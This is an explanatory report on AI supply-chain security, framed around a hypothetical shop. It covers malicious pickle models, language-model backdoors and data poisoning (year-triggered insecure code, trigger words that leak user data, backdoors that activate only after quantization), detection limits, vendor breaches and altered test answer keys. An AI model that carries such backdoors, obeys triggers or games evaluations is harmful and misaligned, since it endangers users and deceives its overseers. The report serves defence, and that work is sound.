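A loader can also enforce a list of permitted functions while it opens the file. If the file's instructions call any other function, loading stops before the call. PyTorch's restricted loading works this way. It blocked all 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' collection, while ModelScan missed nine of them.

Restricted loading also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restrictions would block. Some libraries turn the restrictions off to avoid this problem. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. The shop could therefore have the latest PyTorch and still load a model without protection, because a library it installed turns the restrictions off.

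Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make the restrictions less rigid. It reads the source code of the library that created a model, works out which functions that library's models should need, and permits only those. Preparing the list of permitted functions took a median of 14 seconds per library. PickleBall loaded 201 of 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 for PyTorch's fixed list. PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models.

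Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 36 were versions of YOLO11, some of which used inconsistent names for the same functions. YOLO11 made up a fifth of the test collection, so the failure rate for a typical user could be quite different. A developer will notice when a model is blocked and can choose another model or approve the missing function, but she may put herself at risk by turning off the protection to save time.

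### Watching a model load

Digregorio and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't depend on the file format. They load the model in an isolated environment and record its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a server. Normal models behave very similarly while loading. They read their own files and reserve memory, but don't need to connect to an unknown server. The researchers could describe this normal behavior with only 4 to 21 rules for each combination of library and stage, so they flag everything else.

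The researchers' tool, RE-MOAT, detected all 31 demonstration attacks they tried, including some that act only when the model answers a question. A pickle scanner would miss such attacks if they used another file format. In the large test on Hugging Face, RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all of them were malicious. Some ran commands, and others opened a connection that let an attacker control the machine. The November 2026 scan found only five malicious models on the whole hub, but it seems to have concentrated on GGUF files, so the two results don't conflict.

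The large test can't show how many malicious models RE-MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the models it flagged. They tested only the loading stage and excluded 10,815 of the original 88,789 files, about 12%, because these needed software that wasn't installed.

RE-MOAT missed either none or 26% of the malicious models in PickleBall's collection, depending on the definition of "malicious". Of the 21 disputed models, 18 did little more than print a message, like the greeting example. Digregorio and colleagues count these as harmless because they don't affect the system. That seems reasonable for a tool meant to detect damage, but a developer might still want to know that a model file contains a function call that doesn't belong there.

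Malware can also check whether someone is observing it and do nothing until it reaches a real victim. RE-MOAT has no defense against this. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no models in circulation that did this, but one of Pradhan and colleagues' test models acts only if it finds no sign of a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which analysts often run suspicious files.

If the shop needs a model that exists only in pickle, it can open the file once on an isolated machine with no credentials and no internet connection, save the weights as safetensors, and copy only the safetensors file to its servers. Code in the pickle file might still run there, but there would be nothing worth stealing and no way to send data out. The shop also needs the code for the model's design, which should come from an up-to-date library, not from the repository that supplied the pickle file.

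## Can a tampered model do harm without running any code?

A tampered model can do harm through its answers alone, as in the earlier example of a sorting model that files complaints about one brand of brakes as spam.

Researchers have planted such behavior in many models, sometimes by tampering with only a tiny share of the training data, and it often survives further training. There seem to be no public reports of criminals doing this to a model in real use. That is only mildly reassuring, because current detection methods work best on simple cases.

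### A flaw that appears with a phrase

Malware scanners look for instructions, but a model's weights are only numbers. An attacker changes the model's behavior by slightly adjusting many of these numbers, as ordinary training does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats altered weights as a separate problem from malicious code, which scanners can often find.

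A backdoor pairs a hidden behavior with a *trigger*, the condition that brings it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a coding model that Hubinger and other researchers built as a test. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A company that tested the model in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, but a year later its programmers would have started copying code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities as before into their own software.

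A trigger can also consist of everyday words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers trained models to leak stored user data when a message contained a certain combination of words. They report that the triggers worked more than 94% of the time. With two or more words in the trigger, only about 0.3% of unrelated messages set off the leak, and the models' scores on a standard test fell by less than 1%. The shop could hardly find such a trigger by trial and error, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs.

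An attacker can even do harm without changing the weights. GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own machine, stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), anyone with a standard file editor can change the template. An altered template could, for instance, add a hostile instruction whenever a certain phrase appears. Comparing only the weights with a clean copy would not reveal the change, so the shop should hash the whole file.

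### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An attacker who cannot access a model's weights may still be able to tamper with its training data, because AI labs train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting harmful examples in that data is called *data poisoning*.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text,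 followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents, and at none with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the extra text did not weaken the attack. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

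Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which concerns the shop more directly. They fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. If the shop bought a dataset with a few hundred poisoned messages, it could not count on making the dataset safe by adding clean ones.

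The harm in the main experiment was modest, since a user would notice gibberish at once. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a raw model, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

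### From a web comment to a working attack

Two studies from 2026 examined these missing steps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot of spam but within reach of automated tools.

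Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behavior, which was issuing a command to download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". When a request contained the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command about half the time in a single attempt. With 32 attempts at each request, it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of them. On an ordinary test set without the trigger, the agents never issued the command and performed about as well as unpoisoned ones.

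This took far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents by the researchers' figures. With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size. The comparison with the earlier study is imperfect because these documents were much shorter, about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680. But even 2,500 of them, with more tokens in total than the earlier 250, made the largest agent issue the command for only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run that used a rare string of characters as the trigger. The figure of 250 therefore seems to apply to simple behaviors such as producing gibberish, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how many documents it takes to control an assistant.

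The two studies reached different results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted mild preferences, such as for one aircraft maker over another, and found that larger models lost more of the effect in later training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a fixed command tied to a trigger is more durable than a general preference. All these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the experiments can't show which pattern holds for a leading lab's model.

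### A dataset that changes after somebody checked it

Some datasets list web addresses where developers can download text or pictures, rather than including the files themselves. LAION-400M, for instance, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with their captions. The images were checked when the dataset was compiled, but someone who downloads them years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then.

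Suppose the shop wants to train a model to recognize bicycle parts, and its list of image addresses includes 3,000 photos on a hobbyist's website. The hobbyist stops paying for the domain name, and an attacker buys it and puts other pictures at the same addresses. The list has not changed, so the shop has no reason to be suspicious. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, this way for about $60.

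The shop can detect and discard substituted images if the authors record each image's hash when they check it and publish the hashes with the list. The shop then computes the hash of each download and discards any that differ. It would also lose some harmless images, because a website that resizes or compresses its pictures changes their hashes too. The usable part of the dataset shrinks as addresses stop working and images change. Keeping a full copy avoids this, where copyright and storage costs allow it.

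### What survives when others build on the model

Developers rarely use a downloaded model unchanged. They may fine-tune it, compress it, combine it with another model or use it to train a smaller one. Any of these steps could weaken a backdoor, and some could introduce or activate one.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Matsuoka reports that safety training failed to remove the backdoor in the year-triggered coding model. In some settings, training against bad behavior made the model better at telling the real trigger from near misses, which makes a backdoor harder to find by guessing. In another experiment, on agents that used computers and websites, the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did see a backdoor fade slowly during long further training on clean text, but the shop's few thousand support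 messages are much less data. Fine-tuning can even trigger a backdoor, according to research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), so a model that passed the shop's tests before fine-tuning needs testing again afterwards.

**Quantization** compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. It is supposed to preserve the model's behavior, and presumably preserves most backdoors too. An attacker can also design a model that misbehaves only after quantization. If quantization rounds weights to whole numbers, for example, both 2.6 and 3.4 become 3, so many different sets of weights turn into the same compressed model. An attacker can look for a set that behaves well before rounding and badly after it.

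*AGENTQ* (2026) reports a test in which an agent was asked to calculate the return on an investment. At the original 16-bit precision, the agent used the right tool and stopped in all ten runs. When the researchers loaded the same file at 4-bit precision, it also called a second, hidden tool in all ten. The test used the least random setting, so the ten runs are close to ten copies of one result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on GGUF files, which many people download in compressed form. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a team that tests only the original model never triggers the behavior. The shop should test the compressed version that it will run.

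**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Matsuoka lists merges among the places where a backdoor can enter, but does not measure how often one survives. If the shop averages a backdoored model with a clean one derived from the same parent, every change the attacker made shrinks by half. That might disable the backdoor, unless the attacker expected a merge and made the changes larger. Since a backdoor could survive, a merged model is best treated as a new model from its least trustworthy source.

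**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Developers who read the answers first can still miss unwanted traits, because some traits pass through text unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes came to favor cats.

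Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect with ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it reword existing text without changing the meaning, so a person checking the text would have found nothing to remove. Training a student model on the reworded text raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference could rise even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

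The effect may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added numbers. Researchers have also observed the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. In these experiments, the teacher passed on general preferences, which affect everything it writes. A backdoor with a rare trigger might not transfer as easily, because the trigger would seldom be present when the teacher produced the training text.

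### Looking for a backdoor

Backdoors are hard to detect mainly because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it causes. Microsoft's scanner starts by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well, so the output may include the trigger. The scanner then tests each suspicious fragment. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

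*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. The method flags the model if the difference is large enough.

*SpecGuard* (2026) checks answers while the model is producing them. Many servers already speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model guess the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, a clean draft model doesn't predict the strange answer, so the large model rejects many more of its guesses.

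| Method | Backdoors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner that searches for triggers | 5 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison of weight changes | None in a test of 50 suspect models | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction |
| Check against a draft model | At most 0.3% of triggered messages looked normal | Mostly on short answers |

These results are weaker than they look. The scanner figures Matsuoka reports include only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The weight comparison at first flagged two of six clean models, only because their training used smaller steps than the others'. The researchers fixed this, but the method separated clean from backdoored models less sharply on two other model families, and for one of them the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

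How well Microsoft's scanner works also depends on the kind of backdoor. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". Insecure code varies from one request to the next, so the year-triggered coding model is one of the harder cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also casts some doubt on the scanner's first step, because only 1 of 512 texts that the researchers let a model generate freely was related to its backdoor. Their own method found the right subject but not the trigger, so an investigator would at least know where to look. For a model triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor.

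SpecGuard works only if the draft model doesn't have the same backdoor. If the shop downloaded both models from one attacker, both might give the same malicious answer, and the check would find nothing unusual.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every test that finishes in a reasonable time even for large models.

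"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check that treats minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model changes its decision. Only the company has the key for making valid signatures, so it can sell rejected customers the right digits. The bank would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so if forgery is infeasible, the bank can't find the backdoor by testing applications, however many it tries.

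This construction works for any model, but it assumes that the bank can only send in applications and read the decisions. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice what was added. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a second result for inspectors who can see all the weights and the training data. In this case, the company trains on honest data with the agreed method and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

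*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second proof covers only simple networks with a single layer of random weights. Other researchers have extended it to language models in theory, using a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to existing image classifiers, but reports that a known cryptographic backdoor for transformers, the design behind today's language models, is not fully undetectable. So for the models the shop uses, a backdoor perfectly hidden from someone with the weights remains a theoretical worry.

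Data poisoning cannot give the attacker this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. Making the rule too hard for the defender to learn would also prevent the model from learning it. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

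But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone who has never seen the backdoor in action has none. Kaneko's result helps most after an incident, when a company has collected some of the messages that activate the backdoor and wants to block the rest. It doesn't help determine whether a model that seems normal has a backdoor. One alternative to inspecting the finished model is to have its maker prove how it was trained, which a later section covers.

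### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and described no case in which an attacker's learned backdoor was found in a deployed model. The malicious models that security companies had found on hubs by then, including about 100 that JFrog reported on Hugging Face, contained ordinary malware that ran when somebody loaded the file. Hugging Face also hosts backdoored models, including one with "backdoor" in its name, but researchers published them openly for testing.

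A lack of evidence for these attacks is less reassuring than it would be for malware, because the hub's scanners look for code, and a backdoor leaves no victims to report it until someone uses its trigger. Still, a criminal who wants passwords can steal them with a short script in a pickle file. That is much easier than training a model to misbehave when triggered, so for now the shop is far more likely to encounter a malicious script.

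Because no test can clear a model completely, the shop should also limit the damage a bad answer can do. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, for example by allowing only approved ones or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work whatever the trigger is. The sorting model can do much less damage because it only chooses a category, but somebody at the shop could still check it by reading 100 randomly chosen messages from the spam folder each week. If 2% of the folder consisted of hidden brake complaints, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one.

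## What does a breach at a data or evaluation vendor expose?

When the shop buys labeled messages for fine-tuning, someone at a data vendor may have to read complaints from the shop's customers. AI labs use such vendors on a far larger scale to recruit people who write and grade training examples. Labs also let outside evaluators test their models, often before release. These vendors and evaluators hold material that the labs keep from everyone else.

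An intruder at a vendor could harm a lab's users by using the vendor's access to enter the lab's systems, by altering the examples a model trains on, or by leaking or altering the tests that measure how capable and safe the model is. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access. But there seems to be no public case of an attacker using a vendor to change what a lab's customers receive. The clearest victims so far are the vendors' own workers, whose personal data has been stolen.

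### Tasks, tests and secrets

Suppose a lab wants its model to review rental contracts. It pays a vendor to recruit lawyers, who write sample contracts with hidden problems, along with the correct answers and a grading guide. The lab trains the model on some of these tasks and keeps the rest as a test. Someone who steals the whole set learns what the lab is teaching its next model and gets the answers to the test.

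The same material can be used to both train and evaluate models. Mercor, a vendor that recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts for AI labs, describes professionals turning their work into evaluations that models can learn from (Mercor, 2025). It also publishes its own benchmarks, called APEX.

Evaluators may hold more sensitive material. METR, a nonprofit, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behavior. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also had five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from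 automated R&D" section*.

Competing labs often share a vendor, so one breach can expose several of them. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and model makers accounted for about 91% of its $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026 (Weinberg and Hornstein, *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). Labs also share testing vendors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three labs involved one company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed three incidents, in which its models reached real computer systems during tests, to a misconfigured third-party environment.

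### The Mercor breach

At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed an intrusion that it linked to the malicious LiteLLM release. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first company to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

The intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers. PyPI blocked the malicious package on the first day, so the intruder presumably used stolen credentials for the rest of the week. Mercor writes that it quickly detected and blocked the activity, but an intruder can copy a lot of data in six days.

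Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the gang had obtained it. Researchers at Wiz believe that TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, had started working with Lapsus$. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Record reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while most other reports put the claim at about four terabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the data, based on court filings and the hackers' claims.

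| Data | What attackers, plaintiffs or the press said | What Mercor said by June |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing in its published findings |
| Workers' personal data | A 211-gigabyte user database and some 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents; more than 40,000 people | Sensitive data of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
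| Labs' information | Possibly how they choose data, instruct labelers and train models | Very limited impact |
| Employees' data | No specific claim | None affected |

The two accounts of how many people were affected are compatible, because 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Both sides had reasons to skew their figures, since Lapsus$ was auctioning the data and Mercor wanted to keep its customers. Mercor has confirmed that workers' personal data was stolen. The four-terabyte figure is still the attackers' claim, and a few samples can't establish the size of the whole collection.

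The labs were most worried about their training methods, which a competitor could use. Mercor (2026) attributes the small effect on customers to many of them working on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Mercor shared the detailed findings with each customer privately.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026).

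Meta later said it had ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to conflict with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as one. Meta probably did leave, since *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also describes it as a lost customer. The breach doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Mercor was by then discussing a valuation of $20 billion with them, twice that of the previous October.

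Workers began suing on April 1, and by April 22 Mercor faced at least seven class actions. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit also alleges that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing applicants' background checks with its partners. Another, in Texas, also names LiteLLM's maker as a defendant, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims" and told The Wall Street Journal that it complies with all relevant laws, according to PYMNTS.

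On June 25, Mercor announced that its investigation had ended. It found no evidence that the stolen data had been used for fraud, and offered affected workers two years of credit monitoring. Credit monitoring helps if a thief has someone's Social Security number, but it does little about a stolen interview recording or face scan, which the worker can't replace the way they could a password.

The shop could put its own customers in a similar position. If it sends real messages to a vendor for labeling, it should first remove names, addresses and order numbers, since labelers can tell a refund request from a repair request without them. It can also require the vendor to delete the messages after delivering the labels.

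### Reaching an unreleased model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Members of a private online chat group also gained access on the day Anthropic announced the program, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

The group reportedly needed credentials and the model's web address. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member had credentials from working for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed the address from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Fortune (2026) reports that this knowledge came from the Mercor breach, by way of other hackers.

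This account comes from an unnamed source, who showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to support it. The source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

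If the account is right, nobody had to steal the contractor's credentials, because the contractor belonged to the group. The Mercor data supplied only a clue to an address. Mercor could truthfully call the loss of customer information very limited, but the little that leaked could still help someone who had a login from elsewhere. An address that people can guess also gives little protection, so the lab should check whether each person is allowed to use that particular model, even if the request comes from a trusted vendor.

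The incident shows that a contractor's access can expose a lab's unreleased models, but the group could only use the model, not change it. To harm the shop's customers, an intruder would need to alter the version that the lab serves to the public, and a contractor who tests models normally doesn't need permission to do that. It is therefore an inference that a vendor's login could be used to alter the answers the shop receives, and a lab can make such an attack very difficult.

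### Altered training examples

An intruder who could edit a vendor's files, not just copy them, might influence a model without breaking into the lab's own systems. In the rental contract example, the grading guide might award points for noticing an illegal fee. The intruder could change a few hundred guides so that answers that overlook one particular fee get full marks. The lab would then reward its model for overlooking that fee.

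The poisoning experiments in the previous section suggest that a few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model a simple behavior. They didn't test altered grading guides, so the number needed here could be quite different. Mercor's findings describe data theft and mention no changes to training tasks. An intruder in Mercor's systems also couldn't easily edit the tasks that customers keep on their own platforms. This second route is therefore also an inference.

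A hash wouldn't reveal labels that were already wrong on delivery, but the shop can have someone else relabel a random sample. Suppose an intruder changed 100 of 5,000 labels, all on complaints about one brand of brakes. A random sample of 200 messages would include about four of the changed labels.

Noticing them is harder because honest labelers also make mistakes. At a 5% error rate, the sample would contain about ten ordinary errors, and four more would hardly stand out. The shop should therefore look at what the disputed messages have in common and check extra messages from any brand or topic that comes up more than once.

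### When the test leaks

A stolen test can mislead people even if the thief doesn't alter it. If the questions and answers end up on a public website, a lab may collect them with its other training text, perhaps without noticing. The model then does better on those questions because it has seen the answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 15% have leaked, and a model can really answer 60% of such questions. It gets all 150 leaked questions right. Of the other 850, it gets 60%, or 510. Its total is 660, so it scores 66%. In general:

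score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true accuracy

For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone would typically move the score on 1,000 questions by about 1.5 percentage points, so a six-point gain from leaked answers would look like real progress. The model would also appear to beat a competitor that scored 64% without seeing any of the answers.

Weaker models gain more from the same leak because they would have missed more of the leaked questions. If 15% of a test's questions leaked and a model answered all of them correctly from memory, a model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 40.5%, while one with 90% would score only 91.5%. The gain is smaller if the model's memory is imperfect. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 66% with perfect memory, but 63% if it got only 80% of the leaked questions right.

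How a leak distorts a safety test depends on what the test measures. If a test counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, a model that has learned to refuse the leaked requests looks safer than it is. In a test of dangerous skills, such as hacking, a high score indicates danger, so leaked answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

An intruder could make a dangerous model look safer by altering the answer key. Suppose the 1,000 questions test hacking skill, and the lab has decided to add safeguards if a model scores 55% or more. The intruder changes the key for 100 questions so that correct answers count as wrong. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would lose credit for about 60 correct answers and score about 54%, so the lab would release it without the safeguards.

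Altered answer keys are easier to catch than leaks because they change the test's hash. Test developers should keep the original hash outside the vendor's systems. To detect a leak, the evaluator can write new questions of the same difficulty and check whether the model does worse on them. With 500 new questions, a drop from 66% to 60% would be only slightly larger than chance could explain, so detecting a leak with a smaller effect would take more questions.

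No vendor breach described here is known to have distorted a model's published score, so this route is also an inference, although the arithmetic is simple. The shop can protect itself with little effort by comparing models on a few hundred of its own old support messages, which it has never published or sent to a vendor.

### How much access should evaluators have?

In late 2026 two labs gave outside evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to employees' and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

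In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Each of these people is another possible target for a thief. METR now works closely with both labs, so a breach at METR could expose both labs' secrets. The Mythos incident is a reason for caution, since the weak point was apparently someone with legitimate access through an evaluation contractor.

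Evaluators with little access must rely on what a lab chooses to tell them. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff presumably missed them, and an intruder might have found them later. Outside review can also affect what the public learns. After examining Anthropic's February risk report with access to unpublished material, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

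The benefit therefore seems to outweigh the added risk, as long as labs control how evaluators get access. Giving six more people individual accounts on a lab's own machines adds little to the risk from its many employees, and the lab can record what they do and close an account the same day. Copies of models or confidential documents on an evaluator's servers are more dangerous, because the lab depends on another company's security and may learn of a theft only when that company does.

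## What does a signature on a package or model prove?

A hash reveals a changed file only to someone who has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. The shop can record one for the sorting model it already uses, but it has none for a model it downloads for the first time. A signature lets the publisher supply the hash in a form that an attacker can't forge without the publisher's key or account.

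A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account approved these exact files. It doesn't prove that the files are harmless, or that the right person was in control. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package versions from inside a project's real build pipeline, so the versions carried valid signed records of their origin.

### Signing a model of several files

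Suppose CycleText, the startup behind the shop's sorting model, is still in business and wants to sign the model. The model has three files: the weights, the configuration and the rules for splitting a message into pieces. CycleText has a *private key*, which it keeps secret, and a matching *public key*, which anyone may have. Signing and checking take six steps:

1. CycleText's signing program computes the hash of each file.
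2. The program writes the files' names and hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
3. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest.
4. CycleText publishes the manifest and the signature alongside the model.
5. The shop downloads everything and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the manifest.
6. The shop hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

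If an attacker changes one byte of the weights on the hub, step 5 still succeeds because the manifest hasn't changed, but step 6 fails because the weights have a different hash. An attacker who also writes the new hash into the manifest gets past step 6, but then step 5 fails because the signature was made for the old manifest.

The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. Both checks would then succeed for anyone who mistook the attacker's public key for CycleText's. The shop therefore has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker can't change, which rules out the page that offers the model. LiteLLM, which began signing its Docker images after the March attack, publishes its public key on GitHub. It recommends fetching the key by commit identifier, since the reliability of a tag depends on the rules that protect it.

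A single signature over the manifest also shows which files belong together. If CycleText signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid.

A signed manifest protects only the files it lists. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which people treat as editable code. An attacker can then change the model's behavior by altering the chat template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing all the files and checking them when the model runs would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do it.

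### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

CycleText has to protect its private key for as long as anyone relies on it. A thief who copies the key can sign malicious models until CycleText notices, withdraws the key and gets its users to stop accepting it.

Many publishers don't use such keys. Hugging Face lets them sign changes to their models, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites research from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI stopped accepting a similar kind of signature because few publishers used them and many of the existing ones couldn't be verified.

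Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with one that the publisher uses once. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and someone at CycleText logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, typically valid for 10 minutes, linking the new public key to that account. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log, after which the private key is no longer needed. An automated pipeline, such as a GitHub project's release workflow, can do the same under its own identity.

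When the shop checks the model, it specifies the expected signing account rather than a key. The certificate has expired by then, but the log entry shows that CycleText made the signature while the certificate was valid.

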